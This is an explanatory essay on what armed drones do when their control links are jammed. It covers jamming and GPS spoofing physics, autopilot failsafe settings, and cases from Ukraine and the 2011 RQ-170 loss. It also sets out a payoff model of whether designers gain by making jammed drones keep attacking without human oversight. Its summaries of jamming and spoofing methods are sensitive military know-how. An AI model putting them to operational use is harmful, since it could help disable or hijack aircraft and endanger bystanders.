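# Jamming, fail-safe defaults and the incentive to build drones that keep attacking

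## What does a drone do when its radio links are jammed?

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. Most armed drones depend on a radio connection to an operator, and an enemy can break that connection by filling its frequency with noise. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the drone will do when commands stop arriving, which is called its lost-link default. Going home, landing or switching off protects people on the ground from an armed aircraft that nobody controls. But these defaults also let an enemy stop an attack with just a jammer, which gives designers a reason to let the drone continue its attack. The strength of that incentive depends first on ordinary radio engineering.

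### Three signals

Two of the signals run between the drone and its operator. The control link carries commands up to the drone and usually sends the camera's picture back down, though the downward half is often called the video link. *SoK*, a survey of drone security (Nassi, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019), describes an uplink for joystick movements and a downlink for video, which carries far more data. Small drones typically receive their commands at 2.4 or 5.8 gigahertz, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026), and their video often travels in the same bands, which are also crowded with Wi-Fi. A few drones are connected to the operator by a trailing cable instead of radio.

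The third signal is for satellite navigation. The drone computes its own position from faint broadcasts by the US Global Positioning System (GPS) and its foreign counterparts.

A drone that loses its command link need not crash, because an onboard flight controller keeps it level. But the operator can no longer steer it, change its target or call off the attack. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of communication security, notes that a temporary loss of both command and video is far more critical for a less autonomous drone than for an autonomous one, which continues its mission.

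If only the video fails, the drone still responds to commands, but its pilot can't see where it is going. This makes an FPV drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies through its own camera, often straight into the target, almost useless. Losing satellite navigation is less serious at first, since a pilot with a working picture can fly by eye, but the drone loses its automatic functions. DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight*, a pilots' guide from August 2026, reports that when both GPS and the onboard vision system fail, drones from DJI, a large Chinese manufacturer, can no longer brake or hover on their own and drift at the speed of the wind.

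### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a false signal, usually a satellite navigation signal, that the receiver mistakes for the real one. *Electromagnetic Attack*, a US Air Force Academy course text on radar, draws the same distinction between noise, which denies information, and deception, which corrupts it.

Jamming interrupts the signal, and the autopilot can detect the interruption and start the lost-link default. Competent spoofing may never trigger the default because it causes no interruption. A crude fake makes the drone's computed position jump, which is easy to notice, but Sharifi and colleagues describe attackers who first copy the genuine satellite signals and then shift them slowly, so that the aircraft drifts off its route without any warning. If the drone does enter its default, and the default is to fly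 home, it will steer by the false position.

### Why the defender often has the stronger signal

Radio waves spread out as they travel. In open space the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter twice as far away arrives a quarter as strong. For a drone that hears both its operator and a jammer:

jammer's signal ÷ operator's signal = (P_jammer ÷ P_operator) × (d_operator ÷ d_jammer)²

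Here P is each transmitter's power, including whatever its antenna adds in the drone's direction, and d is its distance from the drone. If a jammer 0.5 km from the drone and an operator 10 km away have equal power and equal antennas, the operator is 20 times as far away, so the drone receives the jammer's signal 20² = 400 times as strongly. The operator would need 400 times the power to match it.

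The ratio also shifts against the attacker during the flight. Suppose the operator and the jammer are 10.5 km apart and the drone flies straight from one to the other. Halfway, the two signals are equally strong. With 1.5 km to go, the jammer's signal is 36 times stronger than the operator's, and with 100 metres to go it is about 10,800 times stronger. A jammer beside the likely target is therefore most effective over the last stretch, where the pilot has to recognise the target and hit it.

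Radio operators on the ground can overcome jamming by moving closer together until their own signal overpowers the noise. Specialists call this burn-through. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) gives an example with two radios 3 km apart and a slightly more powerful jammer 4 km from one of them. The jamming arrives about twice as strong as the friendly signal, and the radios have to close to 2.5 km before the two signals are equally strong. If the jammer moves in to 3 km, they have to close to 1.9 km. A drone on an attack run does the opposite, moving away from its operator and toward the jammer.

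The factor of 400 applies to open space, and real terrain can raise or lower it. Both transmitters need a line of sight to the drone. A ridge may block the jammer, but if the drone drops low near its target, a ridge may just as easily block the operator's signal. Signals also fade faster close to the ground. Warrington uses a formula in which received power falls with the fourth power of distance, which applies beyond roughly one kilometre when the antennas are less than about five metres high. This faster fading weakens the operator's signal over its long path but doesn't affect the jammer's short one. For a drone skimming the ground, with the change at exactly one kilometre, the factor of 400 would become about 40,000. For a drone flying well above the ground, it stays closer to 400.

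Directional antennas help whichever side has them. An operator whose antenna concentrates its power 400-fold towards the drone cancels the jammer's advantage, provided the antenna stays pointed at the drone and the jammer has no similar antenna. Antenna arrays on the drone can also block signals from the direction of the noise, though Sharifi and colleagues judge that they are too heavy and use too much power for small drones.

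Frequency hopping also makes a link harder to jam. The radio jumps between channels in a sequence that only the drone and its operator share, so a jammer that cannot predict the next channel has to spread its power over all of them. By USAFA's rule of thumb, covering ten times the bandwidth leaves about a tenth of the power in the channel in use. Over a hundred channels, a jammer's 400-fold power advantage would shrink to a factor of four. This holds only against jammers that cannot follow the link. *UAV Traffic Management* reports an experiment by Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec with a jammer that exploits the structure of the radio protocol. Against two generic remote-control systems, its effective distance was 2.4 and 5.7 times that of a jammer that sweeps across the band at the same power.

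To block the video link, a jammer must get noise to the receiver at the ground station rather than to the drone, as the textbook *EW 102* explains. In the example above, a jammer beside the target is 10.5 km from the ground station and the drone is 10 km from it, so the jammer has no advantage from distance. An operator can therefore still get a good picture from a drone that no longer obeys commands. Satellite navigation is easier to jam because its signals come from thousands of kilometres away and arrive very weak. Sharifi and colleagues note that even a modest jammer on the ground can deny them over a wide area.

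### How an autopilot detects a lost link

In common designs, the autopilot can detect that commands have stopped but not why. *Radio Failsafe*, a page from the manual for the widely used open-source autopilot ArduPilot, lists several possible causes: the pilot switched off the transmitter, the drone flew out of range, the receiver lost power, or a wire broke. Jamming also cuts off commands and triggers the same response, so one default has to handle both accidents and attacks.

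An autopilot can't always tell when the pilot's radio link has been lost. Most receivers stop passing signals to the autopilot when contact fails, and others send a value outside the normal range. Some cheap ones keep repeating the last stick positions, which the autopilot treats as live commands. For the link to a ground-station computer, ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* describes a "heartbeat" message that the station sends at regular intervals. The autopilot treats the link as lost if no heartbeat arrives for a set time.

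Those waiting times are a compromise. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, from the manual for PX4, another open-source autopilot, explains that the aircraft keeps following the last known stick position until the timeout expires. It then usually holds its position for a while before doing anything more drastic, so that the pilot can reconnect. If the periods are too short, every brief loss of signal ends a flight, but if the first one is too long, the drone travels a good distance on an outdated command. A short burst of jamming can also disrupt a flight for longer than the jamming lasts, because an ArduPilot copter that has begun flying home keeps doing so after the signal returns, until the pilot changes its mode.

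### The possible defaults

| Default | What it needs | What becomes of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | Basic stabilisation only | Undetermined: the drone hangs still or keeps moving as before |
| Hover, or circle if it has wings | A position estimate, or it drifts | Pauses until the link returns or the battery runs low |
| Land on the spot | A controlled descent and tolerable ground | Ends, possibly within the enemy's reach |
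| Return home | A position fix, a stored home point, enough battery | Ends, with the weapon flying back towards its own side |
| Switch off | Nothing | Ends where the drone falls |
| Continue the planned route | A stored route and a way to navigate it | Continues up to the first step that needs the operator |
| Continue the attack | A target from before the link failed and a way to reach it, or software that finds one | Continues, and nobody can call it off |

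A drone in the last row may reach its target by flying to the target's coordinates. It may also use terminal guidance, which is onboard software that steers it over the last stretch, for instance by keeping the target centred in the camera's picture.

Public manuals for civilian autopilots cover every row except the last. PX4 can ignore the loss, issue a warning, hold position, return, land, stop the motors, or terminate the flight, which may mean releasing a parachute. ArduPilot's list is similar and includes braking to a stop and continuing a preplanned mission. DJI's *Flight Controller*, a page for developers, lists hovering, landing and returning home. DJI's *Control Authority* gives returning home and landing as the standard response but lets a developer override it so that a program on the drone's own computer continues its mission. Continuing without a link is thus an established civilian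 option, useful when a mapping flight passes behind a hill, for example.

Returning home is the default most people would choose, but it is also the one that jamming disrupts most easily. It usually needs satellite navigation, and a defender who jams the control link may well jam GPS too. According to the manuals, PX4 tries to return, lands if it has no global position, and descends if it has no position estimate at all, while ArduPilot lands when GPS is unusable. DJI's support page *How to let the aircraft return to home point when losing connection* warns that the aircraft will hover unless its GPS signal is good at the moment the connection fails. So a drone set to return home may instead come down or hover inside the jammed area if it loses both signals.

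Better navigation would help, but commercial drones have been slow to get it. In January 2026, Sharifi and colleagues found that most off-the-shelf models cannot switch from satellite navigation to another method in flight and depend on "rigid fail-safe behaviours", hovering or returning home. They note that hovering in contested airspace exposes the drone to further attack. Motion sensors can guide an aircraft for seconds or minutes before their errors grow too large, and DroneXL's guide cites ArduPilot's documentation for a realistic limit of 10 to 30 seconds. Cameras can track the ground instead, but not over water or snow. According to the same guide, DJI's enterprise manuals give their working altitude as about 0.5 to 30 metres, over textured ground and in adequate light.

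A small experiment shows what can happen when nobody has chosen a default. Mekdad, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones*, jammed a Crazyflie 2.1, a miniature quadcopter popular with researchers, in a controlled space. Under manual control, the drone held its last command and stayed stable in the air, waiting for a new one. In autonomous flight it crashed, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a safe mode. This looks like the reverse of the rule in *UAV Traffic Management* that autonomous drones fly on and manual ones get into trouble. The reason is probably that the Crazyflie's program sent its instructions through the ground computer's radio, so jamming cut off the program as well as the human. The test covered only one small drone, so it is weak evidence about larger aircraft, but it does show that a drone described as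 autonomous may still need its radio link if its software runs on the ground.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and autonomous

Engineers distinguish systems by what they do after a fault. A fail-safe system moves to a state in which it can do little harm, as a train does when its brakes clamp on after a loss of air pressure. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job. Some airliners, for example, can complete an automatic landing after a component has failed. When an armed drone loses its control link, a fail-safe default ends the attack by making the drone return home, hover, land or switch off. A fail-operational default continues the mission, including the attack. Holding the last command can have either result, depending on whether the drone was hovering or already diving when it lost the link.

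A drone can be fail-operational without being autonomous. US policy calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can wait or search over an area before diving on a target. If its link fails after its operator has selected a particular radar, and it flies on and strikes that radar, its default is fail-operational but the weapon is still semi-autonomous. If it instead searches the area and dives on whatever its software classifies as a radar, it is choosing among objects that no person has looked at, and it is much closer to an autonomous weapon. The phrase "target groups" leaves some room for argument about where the line between the two categories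 falls.

"Safe" can mean safe for bystanders or safe for the mission. Civil aviation uses the first sense. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, expects a drone that loses its link to perform "a predictable or planned maneuver". Air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft clear of a drone if they can predict its next move. The FAA defines lost-link procedures as measures that keep the aircraft's operation safe. If the link cannot be restored, the flight has to end.

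An armed force also wants to protect the mission from the enemy, and a predictable response to jamming is a weakness that enemies have tried to exploit. Programming the drone to keep attacking when jammed protects the mission but removes the operator's last chance to stop a mistake. Fail-safe defaults end the attack but can still endanger bystanders. A drone that switches off above a street falls there with its warhead, and one that flies home brings a live weapon back to the people who launched it.

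## Have enemies exploited drones' fail-safe behaviour?

An enemy who interferes with a drone's signals can hope to make it break off and either leave or come down (denial), to take possession of it (capture), or to follow it home to its operator (tracing).

In any of these, the drone's fail-safe default may be decisive or may hardly matter. The enemy has exploited the default only if the drone would have fared better with a different one. When jamming cuts off the pilot's picture from an FPV drone and the drone hits a tree, for example, no other default would have saved the attack. There is plenty of evidence that jamming works, but much less that anyone has exploited a fail-safe default in this sense.

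### Denial

Most of the evidence on denial comes from the war in Ukraine, where both armies fly large numbers of commercial quadcopters. *Meatgrinder* (2023), a study of Russian tactics from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones a month. Russia had roughly one major electronic-warfare system for every 10 km of front, mostly for use against drones, and its platoons usually had their own directional jammers.

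The estimate covers losses from every cause, presumably including drones that soldiers shot down or pilots crashed. The study lists Russian interference with satellite navigation as one cause but doesn't give its share of the losses. The estimate also omits attacks that interference stopped without destroying the drone, because a drone that abandons its attack and returns safely doesn't count as a loss.

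Fail-safe defaults probably did operate in many of these cases. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019), a South Korean study of drone hijacking, describes hovering and landing as the usual effects of anti-drone jammers. But the defaults may not have prevented many Ukrainian attacks. A commercial quadcopter of 2023 generally needed its pilot to find the target and aim, so it would not have completed the attack once jammed, whatever its default.

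More recent totals are larger, but they don't show what share of the drones was lost to jamming. UK Defence Journal (2026) reported that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted more than 260,000 verified engagements against Russian drones between January and 11 August 2026, about 35,000 a month. The General Staff claimed 1,835 Russian drones in a single day that August, but it uses a different reporting system, so the two counts are not equivalent. Neither can update RUSI's estimate for Ukraine, because both cover Russian losses.

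Noh and colleagues complain that jamming makes an intruding drone stop over the site that needs protection, with any explosives still on board. They also expect terrorists to get around jammers by sending drones on autopilot, with no remote controller.

Russia's Shahed is a long-range attack drone of Iranian design that crashes into its target. The basic version flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. It has no control link, so it has no lost-link default for an enemy to exploit. Ukraine's electronic-warfare units jam or spoof its satellite navigation instead.

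How often this succeeds is hard to tell. In late 2024 the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, reported that the share of Russian drones "lost" to electronic warfare had risen to 45% over two months, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. But a lost drone was not necessarily diverted, and some of the 45% may have been drones that nobody was still tracking. Pavlo Yelizarov, deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, has described the old tracking method, under which drones could vanish from the statistics when they crossed from one region to another, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026).

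Newer figures mostly count drones stopped by electronic warfare together with those shot down by guns and missiles. After an overnight attack on 23–24 February 2026, Ukraine's air force reported 111 of 133 drones "shot down or suppressed", or 83%, according to ArmyInform's *Air Force* (2026). Interceptor drones also contribute to such totals. By the end of that winter, they accounted for about 30% of the Russian drones Ukraine destroyed, according to Romanenko's *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (2026). Russia has also made Shaheds harder to mislead. Their antennas now resist interference, so Ukraine needs more stations to suppress each one, air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat says in Ukrinform's *Russia upgrades Shahed drones with new tech, EW protection*.

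Spoofing apparently brings some drones down intact. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025), a newsletter article, reports that false signals were causing some Shaheds to land. This is close to capture, though controlling where a drone lands is harder than making it land.

### Capture

The best-known claim of capture involves an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed, stealthy surveillance drone that the CIA lost contact with near the Afghan-Iranian border on 29 November 2011. Iran announced on 4 December that it had the drone and showed it, largely intact, on television four days later. US officials eventually confirmed the capture, but the two governments disagree about how the aircraft came down.

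An Iranian engineer who was studying the drone claimed that Iran had exploited its fail-safe default. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, he says that Iran first jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. Iran then sent false GPS signals that made it land itself at a site in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. He blamed the damage to its underside on a difference of a few metres between the altitudes of the two places. If he was right, the capture depended on the fail-safe default. Jamming alone would have sent the aircraft home, and if Iran had only spoofed the GPS signals, the operators might have noticed the error and corrected it.

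US officials drew the opposite conclusion from the same default. According to Dawn (2011), they reasoned that the drone would have flown back to base if it had lost its data link, so its failure to return suggested a malfunction. John Bumgarner, a security specialist, made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times' *Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets*. He said jamming the link was technically possible, but the fail-safe should then have taken the drone home. This is a good argument against jamming alone, but not against the engineer's account, in which the drone did try to go home.

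A better reason for doubt is that military GPS signals are encrypted and very hard to imitate. Ted Beneigh, an expert on uncrewed aircraft, told the Associated Press that Iran was "highly unlikely" to have a system that could interfere with them. Todd Humphreys, who runs a radio-navigation laboratory at the University of Texas, found the claim not credible for the same reason, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012). Some experts have suggested that Iran got around the encryption by jamming the military signal and spoofing the civilian one. This might have worked if the drone fell back on civilian GPS, but it is not known whether it did. WIRED's *Iran’s Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) called the claim not implausible, but said such an attack would be far harder than Iran made it sound.

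Officials also doubted that Iran could have jammed the control link, because it was encrypted and ran through a satellite. Encryption stops an enemy from forging commands but doesn't prevent jamming, since noise drowns out an encrypted signal as easily as an unencrypted one. The satellite link gives more protection, because an antenna that points upwards picks up relatively little from a jammer on the ground.

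The engineer was also anonymous, and Iran had at first said that it shot the drone down. But the American explanation also has gaps. "The Iranians had nothing to do with it," an official told the Associated Press. A CIA review attributed the loss to a technical fault, according to a Fox News report that the Iran Times relayed. One of the drone's three main data streams had apparently sent bad information to the operator, who may have landed the drone in Iran without knowing it. The investigators could not reproduce the fault.

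Links can fail without enemy interference. In 2010, a software glitch cut pilots off from an uncrewed US military helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes, which flew on by itself for 30 minutes (Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues, 2018, *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety*). A malfunction seems the likelier explanation for the loss of the RQ-170, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

Another surveillance drone, a US Navy MQ-4C, disappeared over the Persian Gulf on 9 April 2026 after sending a general distress code and, by some accounts, the code for lost communications. Responsible Statecraft describes fears that Iran had attacked it or tricked it into landing, but a broken radio could equally explain a lost-communications code.

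Iran's claim led Humphreys and his students to test whether false signals could steer a drone that relied on civilian GPS. In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, they tested a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone about a metre and a half long, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that the drone was hovering about 18 metres up when the team began transmitting from a hilltop 620 metres away. The false signals made its navigation software calculate that it was rising, so the autopilot made it descend. A safety pilot took over just before it would have hit the ground. Across this test and others at the university, the team achieved short-term control in three dimensions.

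This test supports only half of the Iranian engineer's account. False GPS signals can move a drone, but the test did not depend on jamming the control link or triggering a lost-link default, and the safety pilot's commands still got through. The team describes the aircraft as "stock", but Rees (2012), in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, reported that the manufacturer, Adaptive Flight, said a mode for flying without GPS was off during the test. With that mode on, the spoofing might have failed.

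Crashing a drone with false GPS is much easier than landing it. Shepard and colleagues explain that precise control requires the spoofer to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, because the autopilot is correcting for errors that don't exist. In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014), Kerns and colleagues analysed how a spoofer might capture a drone without alerting its GPS receiver or navigation software. In their field test they gained rudimentary control of a helicopter drone, but the navigation errors became unrecoverable and it crashed. Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues were still working through the obstacles to a complete takeover without a crash in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (2022). Landing an RQ-170 almost undamaged would have taken considerably more control than the Texas team demonstrated.

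The study by Noh and colleagues bears most directly on fail-safe behaviour. It examined how four consumer drone models respond when satellite navigation fails during a planned route, rather than when the control link is lost. The researchers then tried to steer each model in directions they chose.

| Drone | When satellite navigation fails | When a signal returns | Error in direction under spoofing |
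|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovers without GPS | Hovers with GPS | Less than 20° in field tests |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovers without GPS | Hovers with GPS | Less than 3° in field tests |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers | Resumes its route | Less than 10° in field tests |
| 3DR Solo | Hovers without GPS | Does not recover automatically | Less than 9° in simulation |

An error of 3° in direction puts a drone about 26 metres off course after half a kilometre, and an error of 20° puts it about 170 metres off. Directing a drone this accurately is enough to remove it from an airport, but not to land it on a particular spot.

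The DJI and Parrot drones were vulnerable because they resumed satellite navigation as soon as they received a signal, genuine or false. This recovery procedure makes sense in a city, where tall buildings often block the satellites for a while, but its designers had not considered spoofing. The Solo, by contrast, compares its GPS speed with its motion sensors and stops using GPS after repeated disagreements. False GPS signals can't steer it after that, so the simulated hijacking worked only as long as the fail-safe did not trigger.

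A stricter fail-safe would block this attack but would also interrupt many flights that aren't being spoofed, because poor reception in a city can look like spoofing. Noh and colleagues argue that people attacking with drones would accept some risk of spoofing rather than let false alarms stop their missions. A drone that resists interruption may therefore be easier to spoof.

Capture may not require spoofing. Afman and colleagues point out that a thief could cut a drone's communications, wait for it to hover and eventually land, and take the payload or the whole aircraft. This is a hypothetical scenario about civilian drones, not a recorded case. On a battlefield, the drone would also have to land where the enemy could reach it.

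### Tracing

Returning home keeps a drone out of enemy hands but may give away its operator. Nassi and colleagues list finding the operator of a malicious drone as an open problem. If the drone flies back to its take-off point after losing its link, a defender could jam it and follow it there. This tactic would depend on the return default, because a drone that hovered or crashed wouldn't lead the defender back. The risk is an inference from how the return function works, and it has limits.

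For the drone to fly home, the defender would have to jam its control link but not its satellite navigation, and some commercial jammers block both. The drone may also head for the wrong place. When Afman and colleagues searched online discussions of runaway drones, the most common cause was the return function. Impatient owners had taken off before the drone saved its new home point, so it flew towards an old one, sometimes several states away. A military crew can also work at a distance from its launch site. The drone's stored data may be a better way to find the operator, and Afman and colleagues recommend developing forensic methods for identifying wrongdoers from recovered drones.

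### When a fail-safe default costs an attack

If jamming can stop an attack, there is an incentive to build drones that keep attacking, even if the enemy can't capture or trace them. An enemy can stop an attack this way without faking a GPS signal or knowing what the drone will do next. Evidence from Ukraine supports the claim that jamming can stop attacks, although the loss figures don't separate jamming from other causes.

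A jammed drone that can't find or hit a target without its pilot gives up very little by returning home or landing. But if its software can finish the attack, this fail-safe default means abandoning an attack that might have succeeded. The disadvantage therefore grows as onboard guidance improves, and the quadcopter losses of 2023 are a poor guide to its size. Drones without a control link are still vulnerable to electronic attack, since Ukraine appears to have sent some Shaheds astray through their satellite navigation.

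## Does a predictable retreat push designers towards weapons that keep attacking?

The argument that fail-safe defaults push designers towards weapons that keep attacking has five steps:

1. Jamming a control link is cheap and often works.
2. The enemy knows the drone's lost-link default, or soon learns it.
3. The default ends the attack.
4. So the enemy jams.
5. So the designer does better with a drone that continues the attack.

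Some engineers already design defences around a drone's fail-safe default. *Distributed Estimation and Control for Jamming an Aerial Target With Multiple Agents* (2023) describes a team of drones that track an intruder by radar and jam it as they follow. The researchers assume that uninterrupted jamming will trigger the intruder's default and end its mission. They had confirmed in an earlier experiment that a drone will land by itself when jammed, but they make the assumption only because most off-the-shelf drones have such defaults for public safety, and a military drone may behave differently.

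*Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) calls automatic responses to faults "yet another attack surface". Hovering makes a jammed drone easier to shoot down or capture. Self-destruction is meant to keep a drone out of enemy hands, but an enemy who can make the drone's sensors register a capture can make the drone destroy itself.

Neither paper concludes that the drone should keep attacking. That step comes from people who write about military policy.

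### Who has made the argument

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the legal scholars Anderson and Waxman noted that an enemy could jam or hack the link between a weapon and its operator. They wrote that one response might be "severing" the link and leaving the robot to its own programming, or even making the robot genuinely autonomous. They raised this as a possibility without recommending it, and expected genuinely autonomous weapons to remain rare for the foreseeable future.

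Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, made the case more strongly in *Army of None* (2018). He points out that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan generally couldn't jam American drones, but that a major power almost certainly could. In such conditions, he writes, "autonomy is a must if robotic systems are to be effective". In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, published in Foreign Affairs, he adds that an autonomous drone has no vulnerable link, so the defender has to find and destroy the drone itself.

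More recent authors draw on the war in Ukraine. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, calls the link to the operator the "one critical weakness" of today's uncrewed systems and warns that most become "scrap" without it. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who said the war had demonstrated "the utility of AI-enabled weapons and their necessity" where electronic warfare disrupts remote control. Goncharuk, who runs a company that develops autonomous systems for drones, concludes that onboard intelligence is "the only option" when the data link or GPS is unreliable. His conclusion is too strong, because a cable, a better radio or a target chosen before launch may also solve the problem.

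All these authors are mainly concerned with drones that can't do their job without a link, so their argument supports building better onboard software, whatever the drone does by default when it loses the link. A predictable retreat becomes a real disadvantage only once that software can finish an attack.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, comes closer to describing that drawback in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. He proposes that a weapon should lose some of its permissions when its link, navigation or sensors deteriorate, then raises the objection that an enemy who knows this rule "will jam continuously and create sanctuary", meaning an area that the weapon cannot attack because jamming there triggers its fail-safe default.

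Jamming is also only one of several reasons for making weapons more autonomous. Goncharuk reports that Ukraine is short of drone pilots and needs at least three months to train one to a basic level. Scharre writes that one round-the-clock Predator or Reaper patrol takes seven to ten pilots. Armies would want drones that need fewer people even if their links couldn't be jammed. The spread of onboard autonomy is therefore poor evidence that predictable retreats caused it.

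### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows how the incentive works. Its numbers are invented, so it can't show how strong the incentive is in any real war.

In this example, a drone attacks a target, and destroying it raises the attacker's payoff by 100 and lowers the defender's by 100. The drone has a 0.6 chance of hitting the target with its control link and a 0.3 chance without it. Jamming always breaks the link and lowers the defender's payoff by 5. A drone that returns home adds 2 to the attacker's payoff. A drone that attacks without the link also has a 0.1 chance of striking the wrong thing, which lowers the attacker's payoff by W. The designer first chooses whether the drone returns home or keeps attacking when it loses the link. The defender knows this choice when deciding whether to jam.

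| Default | Defender does not jam | Defender jams |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | Defender loses 60; attacker gains 60 | Defender loses 5; attacker gains 2 |
| Continue the attack | Defender loses 60; attacker gains 60 | Defender loses 35; attacker gains 30 − 0.1W |

Averaged over many attacks, jamming cuts the defender's loss from 60 to 5 against a drone that returns, and from 60 to 35 against one that continues. The 35 consists of 30 in damage from the drone and 5 for the cost of jamming. The defender therefore jams in both cases. Jamming would stop being worthwhile only if the drone's chance of hitting without a link reached 0.55, because it would then save no more than it costs.

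Since the defender jams either way, the designer has to choose between 2 and 30 − 0.1W. Continuing is better if

W < (hit chance without a link × target's value − value of a returned drone) ÷ chance of a wrong strike

which is (0.3 × 100 − 2) ÷ 0.1 = 280. So the designer gains by continuing unless a wrong strike costs at least 2.8 times as much as the target is worth.

W is the harm that the attacker's side takes into account, which may be much less than the harm to the victims. An army that cares mainly about its own soldiers will set W high when those soldiers are near the target and low when the drone is far behind enemy lines. Another army might give civilian deaths heavy weight everywhere. The two armies could sensibly choose different defaults for the same drone.

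Some of the harm may also fall on the defender. If a wrong strike would kill the defender's own civilians, and the defender put that loss at more than 250, it would do better not to jam. The drone's operator would then keep control, but only because jamming the drone would be so dangerous to the people living near the target.

### Targets chosen before the link fails

Scharre notes that a semi-autonomous weapon without communications could still strike targets that people authorised beforehand, as cruise missiles do. This is practical mainly for fixed targets, though it might work for an easily identified mobile target in a confined area.

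The incentive to continue may be greatest in these cases. If a drone without a link has a 0.5 chance of hitting a fixed radar station and only a 0.02 chance of a wrong strike, the limit on W rises from 280 to 2,400. The designer would then choose to have the drone continue even if a wrong strike counted as much as hitting twenty radar stations.

Mobile targets are harder to attack without a communications link. If an air defence launcher has moved since the operator last saw it, only a weapon that searches for and selects its own target can attack it. Scharre accepts that such a weapon would be useful but warns that nobody could recall it if it failed or if the enemy tricked it. In 2018 he found it hard to argue that fully autonomous weapons were necessary, except for immediate self-defence, and the main reason for building them seemed to him to be the fear that others would.

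That fear persists. Petraeus and Flanagan's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) predicts that the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose. The prediction concerns speed as well as jamming, so it would put pressure on designers even if enemies never learned what a drone does by default when jammed.

### How an enemy can exploit a predictable attack

A defender who knows that a jammed drone will continue can prepare for that too. Suppose the defender sets out decoys that reduce the unsupervised drone's chance of hitting the target to 0.1 and raise its chance of a wrong strike to 0.3. Jamming now leaves the defender with a loss of 15 instead of 35, so the decoys are worth up to 20 per attack to the defender. The attacker gets 10 − 0.3W if the drone continues and still gets 2 if it returns. Continuing is therefore better only if W is below (10 − 2) ÷ 0.3, or about 27, compared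 with 280 without decoys.

Jamming makes decoys more effective. A pilot with a good picture might recognise a dummy tank, but jamming takes away the pilot's control and leaves the decision to the software. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that jammed settings are where autonomy is most useful and AI is most fragile.

Some wrong strikes, however, do the attacker little harm. If the drone blows up a plywood dummy, the attacker has lost a drone and wasted a sortie, and W may be close to zero. With W at zero, continuing is still worth 10 against 2, so cheap dummies alone would not persuade the designer to make the drone return. The attacker has more to fear from a deception that directs the drone at civilians or the attacker's own troops.

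Scharre expects enemies to exploit the fixed rules that autonomous weapons follow. He quotes the analyst Michael Carl Haas, who lists possible tactics that include moving weapons into busy city districts or next to dams, disguising them as something an attacker may not strike, and making protected objects look like military ones. Scharre adds that if a robot is allowed to defend itself without a human decision, someone could shoot at it and then hide behind civilians, so that it kills the civilians when it fires back. People can sometimes recognise such a trick, but a weapon that follows fixed rules cannot decide that they no longer suit the situation.

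### What jamming costs the defender

A cost of 5 may be too low. A jammer is a powerful radio transmitter, so an enemy with direction-finding equipment can locate and attack it. Jamming can also disrupt the defender's own radios and drones if they use nearby frequencies. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) warns that drones that jam an attacker in self-defence may also jam friendly drones nearby.

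In the model, jamming a drone is worth up to 60 to the defender if the drone returns home when jammed, but only up to 30 if it continues. If jamming cost 40, the defender would jam the first drone but not the second, so the second drone's operator would keep the link and stay in control. A drone set to attack without supervision could therefore almost never do so. This is the best case for a fail-operational default, because the attacker keeps the full value of the attack and W hardly matters.

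The Soviet Union applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. Its Perimeter system, as Scharre describes it, was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American first strike killed the Soviet leadership. Accounts differ on the details. Leaders could activate the system in a crisis. If it then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and received no order to stop, it would pass launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker. This reduced the incentive to attack the Soviet command, because such an attack would not have prevented retaliation. But if the system had falsely detected an explosion and no one had stopped it, the result could have been nuclear war.

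Drones differ from Perimeter in two ways that weaken the case. Their links often fail by accident, so some drones would attack unsupervised even if the enemy never jammed them. And a defender rarely switches on a jammer for one drone. If it is already jamming to stop a hundred others, jamming this one as well takes almost no extra effort.

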